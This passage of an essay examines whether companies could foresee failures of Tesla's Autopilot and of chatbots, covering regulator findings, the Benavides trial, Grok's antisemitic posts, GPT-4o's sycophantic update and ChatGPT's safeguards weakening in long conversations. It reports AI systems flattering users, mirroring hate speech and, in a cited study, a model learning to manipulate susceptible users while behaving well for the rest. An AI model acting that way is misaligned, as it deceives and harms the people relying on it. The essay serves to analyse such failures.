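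### Tesla's defense

Tesla mainly argues that Autopilot only assists the driver, who remains responsible for the car and has to judge whether the road is suitable. Engineers define Level 2 automation the same way, and NHTSA took the same view of the driver's duty. By that definition, the driver is responsible for responding to a trailer that Autopilot does not detect. In both Florida crashes, the NTSB listed the truck driver's and the Tesla driver's failures ahead of anything Tesla had done.

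Tesla could also argue that it gave drivers many warnings, and that few products are safe for someone who ignores so many. The warnings NHTSA listed in 2017 included the manual, the notes that came with each software update, an agreement the owner had to accept before using Autosteer, and a message every time Autosteer came on that told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The Williston driver saw further warnings on his fatal trip and kept taking his hands off the wheel. In the Mountain View crash, the driver was probably playing a game.

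Other carmakers had the same problem with crossing traffic and dealt with it in the same way. BMW's manual, for example, warned that its cruise control would not slow down for cross traffic. Tesla's own manual ruled out using Autopilot on the kind of road where both Florida drivers died. If they had followed the manual, neither would have been using Autopilot when a truck crossed in front of him.

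Tesla had told customers not to use Autosteer on ordinary highways, where traffic can cross. That exclusion is good evidence against the drivers, but it is also the best evidence that Tesla knew about the danger. Microsoft could plausibly deny having expected a two-hour conversation about Bing Chat's feelings, but Tesla had warned about the very roads where crossing traffic occurs. It did not need to list the trucks, tractors and school buses that might cross, because it had already defined the class of input by type of road, which could be identified with a map.

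Tesla expected people to ignore the manual. In its first investigation, NHTSA used its legal powers to ask what kinds of misuse Tesla had considered. It concluded that during development Tesla's engineers had thought about drivers using Autopilot outside the intended conditions, failing to pay attention and even falling asleep. This is called foreseeable misuse: it goes against the instructions, but a maker could expect it and should design for it. NHTSA wrote that drivers do not always read the manual and that manufacturers have to design "with the inattentive driver in mind". A driver whose Tesla hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018 told investigators that he had received the manual but had not read it.

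Even a driver who had read the manual might have been confused. NTSB board member Christopher Hart pointed out that US-27A, where the Williston driver died, is arguably a "highway". Another passage of the manual was clearer, describing roads with entry and exit ramps. But Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings, which US-27A has. The car's own software also classed US-27A as a preferred road, so Tesla can hardly blame the driver for choosing an obviously unsuitable one. By 2020, according to Insurance Journal, Tesla's manuals warned that Autopilot was for limited-access highways with no cross traffic.

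### The regulator changes its mind

Tesla's best evidence that it acted reasonably is that NHTSA agreed for several years. The regulator closed its Williston investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, though it added that closing the case did not rule one out. It called a distraction of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable" and judged that Tesla had dealt adequately with the risk of misuse.

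The NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot for defects. In June 2020, NHTSA (2020) answered that it saw no need for a defect investigation. It also declined to check whether carmakers limited their systems to suitable conditions. It saw no practical way to write a single test, because the conditions include weather, light, speed, traffic and road type, and the systems differ between companies and change with software updates.

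This is a reasonable objection to a general rule, because a regulator has to write a test that works for every manufacturer and every condition. It applies much less to Tesla, which had to restrict one product by one condition that its cars were already using maps to assess. Tesla's managers could still fairly say that two federal agencies disagreed, and that the one with the power to order a recall had not asked for a change.

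NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after 12 crashes in which Teslas had hit parked police and fire vehicles. By the time it finished, in April 2024, the investigation covered about two million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) gives the results. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023, and set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not on or there was too little information. They analyzed the remaining 467 further and sorted them into three groups:

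- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145 crashes, the car left the road where there was little grip, such as in the wet.
- In 111 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road.

Foreseeable misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 of the fatal crashes. These 13 crashes, all in the first group, killed 14 people.

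NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and for at least ten seconds in 19. These figures support Tesla's claim that the drivers were inattentive. They also show that too many drivers were inattentive in the same way for Tesla to treat each one as an exception.

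In one crash that NHTSA describes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. The crash was fatal, like those at Williston and Delray Beach, and an attentive driver could have avoided it. NHTSA did not publish how many of the 211 frontal crashes involved crossing traffic, so they cannot all be assumed to resemble the Williston crash.

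On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of every model with Autopilot. It said the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and promised to make the warnings more effective. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among carmakers because Autopilot checked drivers' attention only weakly but let them use the system very widely. The agency then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA describes the remedy as addressing warnings and confusion over which features were on, whereas the NTSB had asked in 2017 for a system that would not operate on unsuitable roads.

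Hindsight may explain part of the change between 2017 and 2024, since NHTSA's investigators judged the second set of crashes knowing that people had died. But they also had much more evidence, including videos and data from hundreds of crashes. It would be unfair to judge Tesla's decisions in 2018 by what NHTSA had learned by 2024. The criticism that Tesla should have limited Autopilot by road type does not depend on those findings, because the NTSB had already argued for such limits by September 2017.

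### Crashes per mile

Judging how dangerous Autopilot is requires knowing how many crashes occurred and how many miles people drove with it on. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report both. Three years later NHTSA was still researching what data to collect, and no reliable crash rate exists.

The best-known figure is from a 2017 report in which NHTSA found that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. According to a footnote, this compares all miles before installation with all miles afterwards, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot. Only about a third of the cars had been driven before they had Autopilot. The drop could therefore have other causes, such as drivers getting used to their cars.

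Tesla's crash data are incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla's automatic reports mostly cover crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A broken antenna or poor cellular coverage can prevent even a severe crash from being reported automatically. Automatic reporting can also make Tesla's record look worse than its competitors', because most of them rely on customers to report crashes. That weakens a claim Consumer Reports made after the Delray Beach crash, in *As NTSB Again Links Death to Autopilot, Tesla Must Act Now*, that such crashes seemed to happen with some frequency in Teslas and not in similar cars. NHTSA therefore looked at how the crashes happened instead of simply comparing counts.

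Even complete data could mislead if they mixed different roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people driving without assistance have 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 1.5 on other roads, and drive equally far on both. Their average is 1.0. Suppose that with Autopilot the rates are 0.6 and 2.0, but that people use it on freeways for 90% of the distance. The average with Autopilot is then

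0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.74.

With these figures, Autopilot looks 26% safer overall but is more dangerous on both kinds of road. Its real figures may be much better. But deciding whether to allow Autopilot on roads with cross traffic requires comparing its crash rate on those roads with that of unassisted drivers on the same roads. An average over all driving, like the one in Musk's 2018 claim that Teslas were about four times better than average, is not enough.

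### The verdict on the four tests

The warnings pass the first test, on dates, more easily than those in either chatbot case. NHTSA's 2011 test results and 2014 guidance predate every Autopilot crash. The Williston crash came almost three years before the Delray Beach crash, and the NTSB's recommendations came 17 months before Delray Beach. All of these are recorded in official documents, so nobody has to rely on an engineer's memory or an anonymous source. The exception is the Mountain View driver's complaint, which the NTSB left out of its statement of the cause.

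The warnings almost certainly reached the people in charge before the later crashes. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Tesla, and Musk publicly discussed both Williston and the monitoring of drivers. How far earlier crashes gave Tesla legal notice was an issue in the Banner and Benavides lawsuits. It is less clear who at Tesla had read the studies from 2011 and 2014 before Williston, but the manual and the engineers' own work on misuse show that the company knew Autopilot was unsuitable for roads with cross traffic and that some drivers would use it there anyway.

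Some warnings resembled the later crash much more closely than others. The Delray Beach and Warrenton crashes were both foreseeable in detail. Delray Beach involved the same type of road as Williston, and again a trailer was crossing, the driver was inattentive and there was no braking. From Williston alone, the Mountain View crash was foreseeable only in general terms. Tesla could have expected that a driver would again be looking away when Autopilot made a mistake, but not that the car would steer into a barrier. The Mountain View driver's complaint did point to that specific failure, though it was a warning to Tesla only if the company heard about it.

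The fourth test is whether a precaution was practical. Limiting Autopilot by road type would have been inexpensive, because the cars already had GPS and maps and Tesla could change their software remotely, as it had done within five months of Williston. The maps would sometimes have been wrong, and customers would have been annoyed to lose Autopilot on roads where they liked using it. But Tesla had told them not to use it there, so it could hardly count that loss as a harm to them, though the company might have lost sales. The limit would not have saved everyone, because inattentive people also hit trucks without Autopilot. Better monitoring would have been more expensive if it needed a camera in every car, which makes the case against Tesla weaker for Mountain View than for Delray Beach. By March 2019 Tesla should have stopped drivers from turning on Autopilot on roads like US 441.

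## Did the same inputs catch later chatbots?

Tesla's warnings came from crashes of its own cars. Another company's failure is easier to dismiss because the product is different. Tay's failure with hostile public posts and Bing Chat's with long, emotional conversations made headlines around the world, but the publicity was not enough to prevent similar problems in later chatbots. In 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed when it encountered hostile posts, and OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

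### Grok and hostile posts

Grok replies publicly to people who mention it on X, the platform that was called Twitter when Tay posted there. According to Maginative, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025. Grok then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. When a user asked it to identify a person in a screenshot, it gave a woman's name and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in a flood. The change stayed in effect for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was online.

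xAI blamed "deprecated code", meaning old code that developers are supposed to stop using. It said this code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). A longer explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, identifies three instructions that caused the trouble. xAI had told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and to understand the tone and context of a post and "reflect that in your response". In a thread that contained hate speech, Grok therefore tended to go along with it instead of refusing or disagreeing.

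Unlike Tay, whose weaknesses were there at launch, Grok had been answering people on X for months before this update changed its instructions. Its record under the old instructions was poor evidence about the new ones, just as Sydney's record in India was poor evidence about GPT-4. As with Tay, strangers supplied hateful text, and the bot published its own version under a company's name before anyone had checked it.

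Microsoft had already reported the mirroring of users' tone as a fault in Bing Chat when xAI wrote it into Grok's instructions. Anyone at xAI who knew of that report had good reason to test the instruction on hostile posts before using it.

Grok's posts also contained a warning. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. Their software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, mostly for obscenity and casual insults. Users usually got such replies by asking Grok to play a character or by swearing at it. One reply, which calls a user a "dipshit", gives the date as March 17, 16 weeks before the July update. The study came too late to warn xAI, but xAI could have read the reply when Grok posted it. The reply was a warning about how users could influence Grok, but not about how bad the result could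 be, because swearing at someone is much milder than praising Hitler.

The figure of 0.09% is probably too low. The software flagged no attacks on ethnic or religious groups at all, although the period included July 8, and Migliarini and colleagues point out that moderators may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them. But if the rate was anywhere near that low in ordinary use, testers could easily have missed the problem. A random sample of 1,000 replies would have had a 41% chance of containing no toxic reply, since

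(1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41.

xAI would have needed to choose hostile threads deliberately and compare Grok's replies under the old and new instructions. After the failure it did something similar, running experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. It could have run them before the update.

Blocking the worst replies also seems to have been practical. On July 8 xAI announced that, since learning of the posts, it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)). A filter would have missed some replies, such as the accusation against the woman in the screenshot, which didn't depend on a slur. Staff watching the account could have limited the damage. The update ran for 16 hours, from 11 p.m. on July 7 to 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI says it noticed the replies that morning, so the update kept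 running for at least three hours afterward.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. It said the underlying language model was not to blame. But on July 12 Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot), and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the company's account a flimsy excuse and points to Musk's wish to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". If the model was partly at fault, better instructions would have prevented only some of the posts.

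That dispute doesn't affect whether xAI should have expected hostile posts. xAI owned X, so it was better placed to know what people write there than Microsoft was in 2016. It has since told Grok to assume that X users' opinions are biased and to avoid engaging with people who try to provoke it. xAI could have given both instructions before the update, which came nine years after Tay.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

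A chatbot that mirrors its users can also fail through sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company released the update.

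The automated tests had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call". So by OpenAI's own account, a warning reached the people who decided on the release, which nobody has shown for Gupta's complaint about Sydney.

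It is less certain how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, and three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI has a motive to make the warning sound vague, and employees may remember it as clearer than it was. The Slack messages would probably show how clear it was, but they are not public.

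OpenAI's decision was more defensible than it looks now. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, notes that odd models are common during development and that OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and outsiders don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that caused no trouble. Even so, the testers' unease about this version justified an afternoon of further testing. After the release, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A tester who tried a list of bad ideas would soon have seen the problem.

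OpenAI also had more specific reasons to look for it. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included the rule "don't be sycophantic", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported an experiment that trained a small language model to earn good ratings from simulated users. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognize them and behaved properly with the rest.

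The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the users' feedback was unrealistic. The experiment showed that this kind of training could produce manipulation, but not how likely that was in a real product. It also suggests that a sycophancy test would not catch all manipulation, because the manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests than they had before training. OpenAI's update was easier to catch, because users complained of flattery right away.

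Untested inputs explain only part of this failure. The people in the A/B test were real users asking their own questions, so OpenAI had tried the model on much the same inputs it would receive after release. But OpenAI had no measurement that counted flattery as a fault. A user who enjoys being flattered gives a thumbs-up, which the company counted as a success. OpenAI also reported a shift in inputs, saying that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

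Withdrawing the update did not solve the problem. OpenAI went back to its version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic, so the company knew that the restored version had the same fault to some degree. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said.

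### Long conversations after Bing Chat

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had a weakness much like the one Microsoft had found in Bing Chat. Its safeguards worked better in "common, short exchanges", and in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that broke its rules.

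Bing Chat had insulted users or declared its love for them, whereas ChatGPT became too accommodating. OpenAI could therefore have learned from the earlier failure that a kind of input was risky, but not that it would have this result. But OpenAI had supplied Bing Chat's model, so it could hardly treat the failure as another company's problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode led to a discussion within OpenAI about how models might manipulate people. The company also had other evidence before the spring of 2025.

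| Date | What OpenAI learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Its model sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts | Later interviews |
| February 2023 | Bing Chat, which used its model, went wrong in long sessions | Microsoft's post at the time |
| August 2024 | Testers of GPT-4o used language that suggested attachment to it | Its own published safety report |
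| Autumn 2024 | In a study with MIT, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes | Published study |
| March 2025 | Users wrote to Altman about ChatGPT's unique understanding of them | Later interviews |

The 2020 tests involved Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tried the model and was alarmed by its answers. She has since said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this after the lawsuits began, so her tests are better evidence than the remark. However, the tests covered dangerous subjects but not long conversations.

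The August 2024 report comes closer. It described a tester telling GPT-4o "This is our last day together" and called for "continued investigation" into how such effects might develop "over longer periods of time" (Quartz). OpenAI had publicly raised the question eight months before the sycophantic update. OpenAI and MIT tried to answer it in their study, which followed 981 people for a month. The researchers had not expected the result, which is hard to interpret because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more in the first place.

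Some of what followed may have surprised OpenAI. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the emails of March 2025 drew attention to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". His claim is plausible for users' belief that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, but less so for emotional dependence. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not tell how common either was.

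OpenAI could have been certain that some distressed people would use ChatGPT. It had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A similar share in April would have been 350,000 people a week.

Microsoft's cap on conversation length would have been a poor remedy for ChatGPT. Many people need long sessions for work or study. A cap might also cut off someone in distress, and they could start a new chat anyway. Testing was a better precaution. OpenAI already checked how its models answered questions about suicide and could have repeated those questions at the end of long conversations. It later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations (The Decoder), so it evidently found a way to measure this.

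The problem has outlasted GPT-4o. In October 2025, Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, considered GPT-5 safer but said it could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes to detect risk that emerges over time.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Adam had died by suicide in April after discussing it with ChatGPT, which sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered in November that the harm resulted from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the service (IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*). It also says the complaint quoted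 his chats selectively and left out difficult facts about his life (OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025)).

"Unforeseeable" is hard to defend if it refers to the class of input, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT since early 2023 to respond to people who talk of harming themselves. But defendants often plead every defense available, so the word is weak evidence of what the company believes. OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). As with Tesla's manual, a rule against a particular use suggests that the company had thought of that use.

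OpenAI has a stronger defense when a case depends on one person's plans. A woman is suing it over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and it argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument does not rebut the charge that the company designed ChatGPT badly for distressed or deluded users as a group.

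The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and in August the judge approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers. In April a federal judge ruled that a family's suit in state court was not reason enough to dismiss its related federal suit. None of these rulings settles whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm.

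The courts also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, and if judges agree, product liability law will not apply, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026). In a case against Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, a court ruled that the chatbot could count as a product because the claims were about its design. Foreseeability would matter to the Raines' negligence claim either way.

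On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while releasing one model after another without enough testing, and that whistleblowers had pointed out the dangers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy as a way of making users dependent. If the states can prove that OpenAI intended this, its statement that it "missed" the problem in April 2025 would be false. The public evidence so far fits the explanation that OpenAI underrated a warning at least as well as it fits intent.

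### Inputs that developers did block

This history includes Grok and ChatGPT because they failed. Developers who block an input in advance seldom make the news, but some successes are known, including a few by the same companies.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released its flattering update without one. This shows that developers could already measure the problem, though it doesn't prove that Claude never flattered anyone. Grok resisted some attacks. Migliarini and colleagues examined all 366 flagged replies and found none in which it had obeyed a direct request for something dangerous, such as instructions for a bomb. By OpenAI's own account, its training for conversations about self-harm worked fairly reliably in short exchanges, which are the most common kind.

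After Krueger's tests and a long internal debate, OpenAI parted ways with Replika, keeping one group of emotionally vulnerable users away from OpenAI's models. In 2021 it prohibited other developers from using the models for "adult content". Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say how far safety concerns caused the break with Replika. Four years later, people were confiding in OpenAI's own chatbot, ChatGPT, much as they had in Replika, and OpenAI could not respond by cutting off an outside developer.

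In each of these failures, the input took a less obvious form than the company had prepared for. Grok could refuse a dangerous request but reproduced hatred from the posts around it. ChatGPT could respond well to a first mention of suicide but badly much later in the conversation. Developers may well have learned from Tay and Bing Chat to expect hostile and distressed users, but a single blunt test question won't show how a chatbot responds when such users approach it indirectly or keep talking to it for hours.

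## How similar must an earlier event be to count as a warning?

Whether Grok's failure repeated Tay's depends on how broadly the failure is described. Both chatbots published hatred that they had picked up from strangers, but only Grok had an instruction to match the tone of a thread. Any two events can be made to look alike or different in this way, so a critic who wants to show that a company had a warning will describe the failure more broadly than the company's lawyers will. American courts have had to deal with this problem in lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, especially *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerns a crash at Key Largo, Florida, eight weeks after the one at Delray Beach.

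### One crash at three levels of detail

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane rural road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe but did not sound an alarm or brake.

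All three descriptions in this table are true of the crash:

| Description | Earlier crashes that fit | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: a driver on Autopilot stops paying attention and the car hits something ahead | Williston, Delray Beach and many others | A better check on drivers' attention |
| Middle: the same, on a road that Tesla's manual rules out | At least Williston and Delray Beach | Software that keeps Autopilot off such roads |
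| Narrow: a driver who is holding the wheel and pressing the accelerator reaches for a dropped phone, runs a stop sign and hits a parked car beyond the end of the road | None that the plaintiffs named | An alarm when the car detects a stop sign or obstacle and the driver is not slowing down |

Tesla had many warnings of the broad event but none of the narrow one. Each description is specific enough to suggest a precaution, so that requirement alone doesn't settle which one to use. It helps to drop details that don't affect the precaution. A camera that watches the driver's eyes would work equally well whatever he was reaching for, so it doesn't matter that no earlier driver had dropped a phone. But pressing the accelerator may switch off automatic braking, so that detail matters to anyone who says the car should have braked. How similar an earlier crash has to be therefore depends on what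 the critic thinks Tesla should have done.

Earlier events can also be similar because they involved the same person, as the most specific precursors of the Key Largo crash did. In three months the driver, McGee, had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he had ignored its warnings. He often turned it back on by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded all this and did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot, though it is unclear whether any employee looked at an individual customer's strikeouts. The records also weaken one of Tesla's better defenses, that it introduced the lockout after Williston to stop inattentive drivers, because McGee could undo the lockout at the side of the road.

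### What the law asks

To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm by doing so. Foreseeability can matter at each step. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A builder who leaves a trench open beside a sidewalk can expect somebody to fall in, so it is no defense that the person who fell was walking backward to take a photograph.

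This leaves room to argue about what the general kind is. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries caused by AI agents, Abungu (2026) expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to stress the particular chain of events. Two judges could then reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

Courts are stricter when a plaintiff wants the jury to hear about earlier accidents. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) requires that the earlier accident be "substantially similar" to the one in the case, that it not be too remote in time, and that its value as evidence outweigh the risk of prejudice or confusion. The plaintiff must prove all three, because jurors who hear about other deaths may punish the company for those as well. The accidents must be similar enough for a jury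 to reasonably infer that the defendant could foresee this type of incident, but they need not be identical.

Many courts require less similarity when the plaintiff offers the earlier accidents only to show notice. This makes sense because a roughly similar accident can give a company reason to investigate, even if it proves nothing about the cause of a later one.

None of these conditions requires counting how often the same circumstances ended harmlessly. The lack of such a count matters less for deciding whether an earlier event gave notice than for judging how dangerous Autopilot was.

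### Which crashes the jury heard about

The trial began on July 14, 2025. The day before, Judge Beth Bloom ruled on which earlier crashes the plaintiffs could mention. She admitted three:

- The Brown crash, which is the one at Williston in 2016, named after the driver, Joshua Brown.
- The Banner crash, which is the one at Delray Beach in March 2019, named after Jeremy Banner.
- A crash in Kanagawa, Japan. A Model X was following a slower vehicle, which moved over to avoid an obstruction. The Tesla sped up to its set speed and, according to the plaintiffs, failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians.

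The plaintiffs called McGee "just another Josh Brown", with a slightly different car model, location and software. Tesla replied that the resemblance was superficial because none of the three earlier drivers had been pressing the accelerator, had his hands on the wheel or had briefly looked away to retrieve a dropped object, and none had hit a vehicle standing sideways off the road.

Bloom held that the jury could weigh these differences in deciding how much the earlier crashes proved, but that the differences did not justify excluding the crashes. All three drivers had been distracted despite Tesla's monitoring. One had been watching a movie and another had fallen asleep. The oldest of the crashes, Williston, had happened just under three years before Key Largo, which was recent enough. She reasoned that even if the accelerator had switched off the emergency brakes, this affected only the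 braking claim, and the plaintiffs also challenged the monitoring, the warnings and the roads on which Autopilot would work.

Her approach of comparing the crashes separately for each alleged defect is a good one, and it gives mixed results:

- On braking, the earlier crashes are weak warnings, because none of those drivers was overriding the car's speed control. One of Tesla's distinctions is less convincing than it sounds, though, since the trailers at Williston and Delray Beach were also side-on to the car.
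- On monitoring, they are strong warnings that drivers stop paying attention. But McGee was holding the wheel, so a stricter rule about hands on the wheel might not have caught him. A camera might have.
- On the choice of road, the two Florida crashes are strong warnings, since Tesla's manual ruled out Autopilot on all of these roads. It is less clear that a restriction would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign.

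Bloom at first excluded 229 other crashes: the 211 frontal crashes in NHTSA's 2024 report and 18 that Tesla had acknowledged in written answers to the plaintiffs. She had asked for the basic facts of each crash, but the plaintiffs had not supplied the models, what the cars had hit, how Autopilot had changed in the meantime, or even whether the crashes happened before or after the Key Largo crash. Without these facts, she could not tell whether their differences from it mattered.

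A week later, with the trial under way, she partly reversed herself. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) allowed the plaintiffs to mention the 18 crashes without going into detail. It also allowed them to use those of the 211 that came before Key Largo, but only to show notice, meaning that Tesla knew of a possible defect. The plaintiffs still described the 211 only in general terms, saying that each time an inattentive driver was using Autopilot and the car hit something directly in its path. Bloom found this broad description, the one in the table, sufficient under the looser test for notice, although the crashes were too poorly described to show a defect.

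A weakness in her reasoning is that she relied on Tesla's 2023 recall filing and NHTSA's later conclusions to show that the crashes had a common cause despite the different models and software. In April 2019 Tesla had only the reports of individual crashes, which are easier to see as one pattern once the common cause is known. This gives Tesla only a limited defense, however, because its engineers had already expected driver inattention while developing Autopilot.

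In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, had never accepted a looser test for notice. It also complained about the effect on the jury. Bloom had told jurors to treat these crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect caused them or that their circumstances were substantially similar, but the plaintiffs could still argue that Tesla had ignored a string of similar accidents. Tesla has a point, because knowing about an accident matters only if it resembled the later one, and it is hard to consider the knowledge while ignoring the resemblance.

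The jury did not hear the clearest warning, the NTSB's 2017 recommendation to limit where Autopilot would work. Congress barred the board's reports from lawsuits for damages so that the board could write frankly, and Judge Bloom applied this rule to its recommendations too. The only NTSB material the plaintiffs could use was individual investigators' factual reports. The recommendation is public, so the jury's verdict is not the best evidence of whether Tesla had a warning.

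Bloom also noted that a warning could count even if it came after McGee bought his car, because Tesla could update the software remotely. For most products, a warning after the sale comes too late to change the design of the item sold. By this reasoning the Delray Beach crash could count, although Tesla had only 55 days to act on it. After the Williston crash, Tesla had needed almost five months to send out new software.

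### What the verdict decided

On August 1, 2025, the jury returned the verdict that Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) puts at $243 million against Tesla. Jurors assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and valued the harm at $129 million. Tesla's share of that was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million,

and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, as Fortune (2025) reported.

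The jury considered only claims of strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful, so the verdict is not a finding of negligence. Foreseeability still matters in such claims. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), one test in Florida is whether a product is as safe as ordinary consumers expect when they use it as intended or "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Another is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. But Tesla's actual knowledge mattered most to the punitive damages, which require intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

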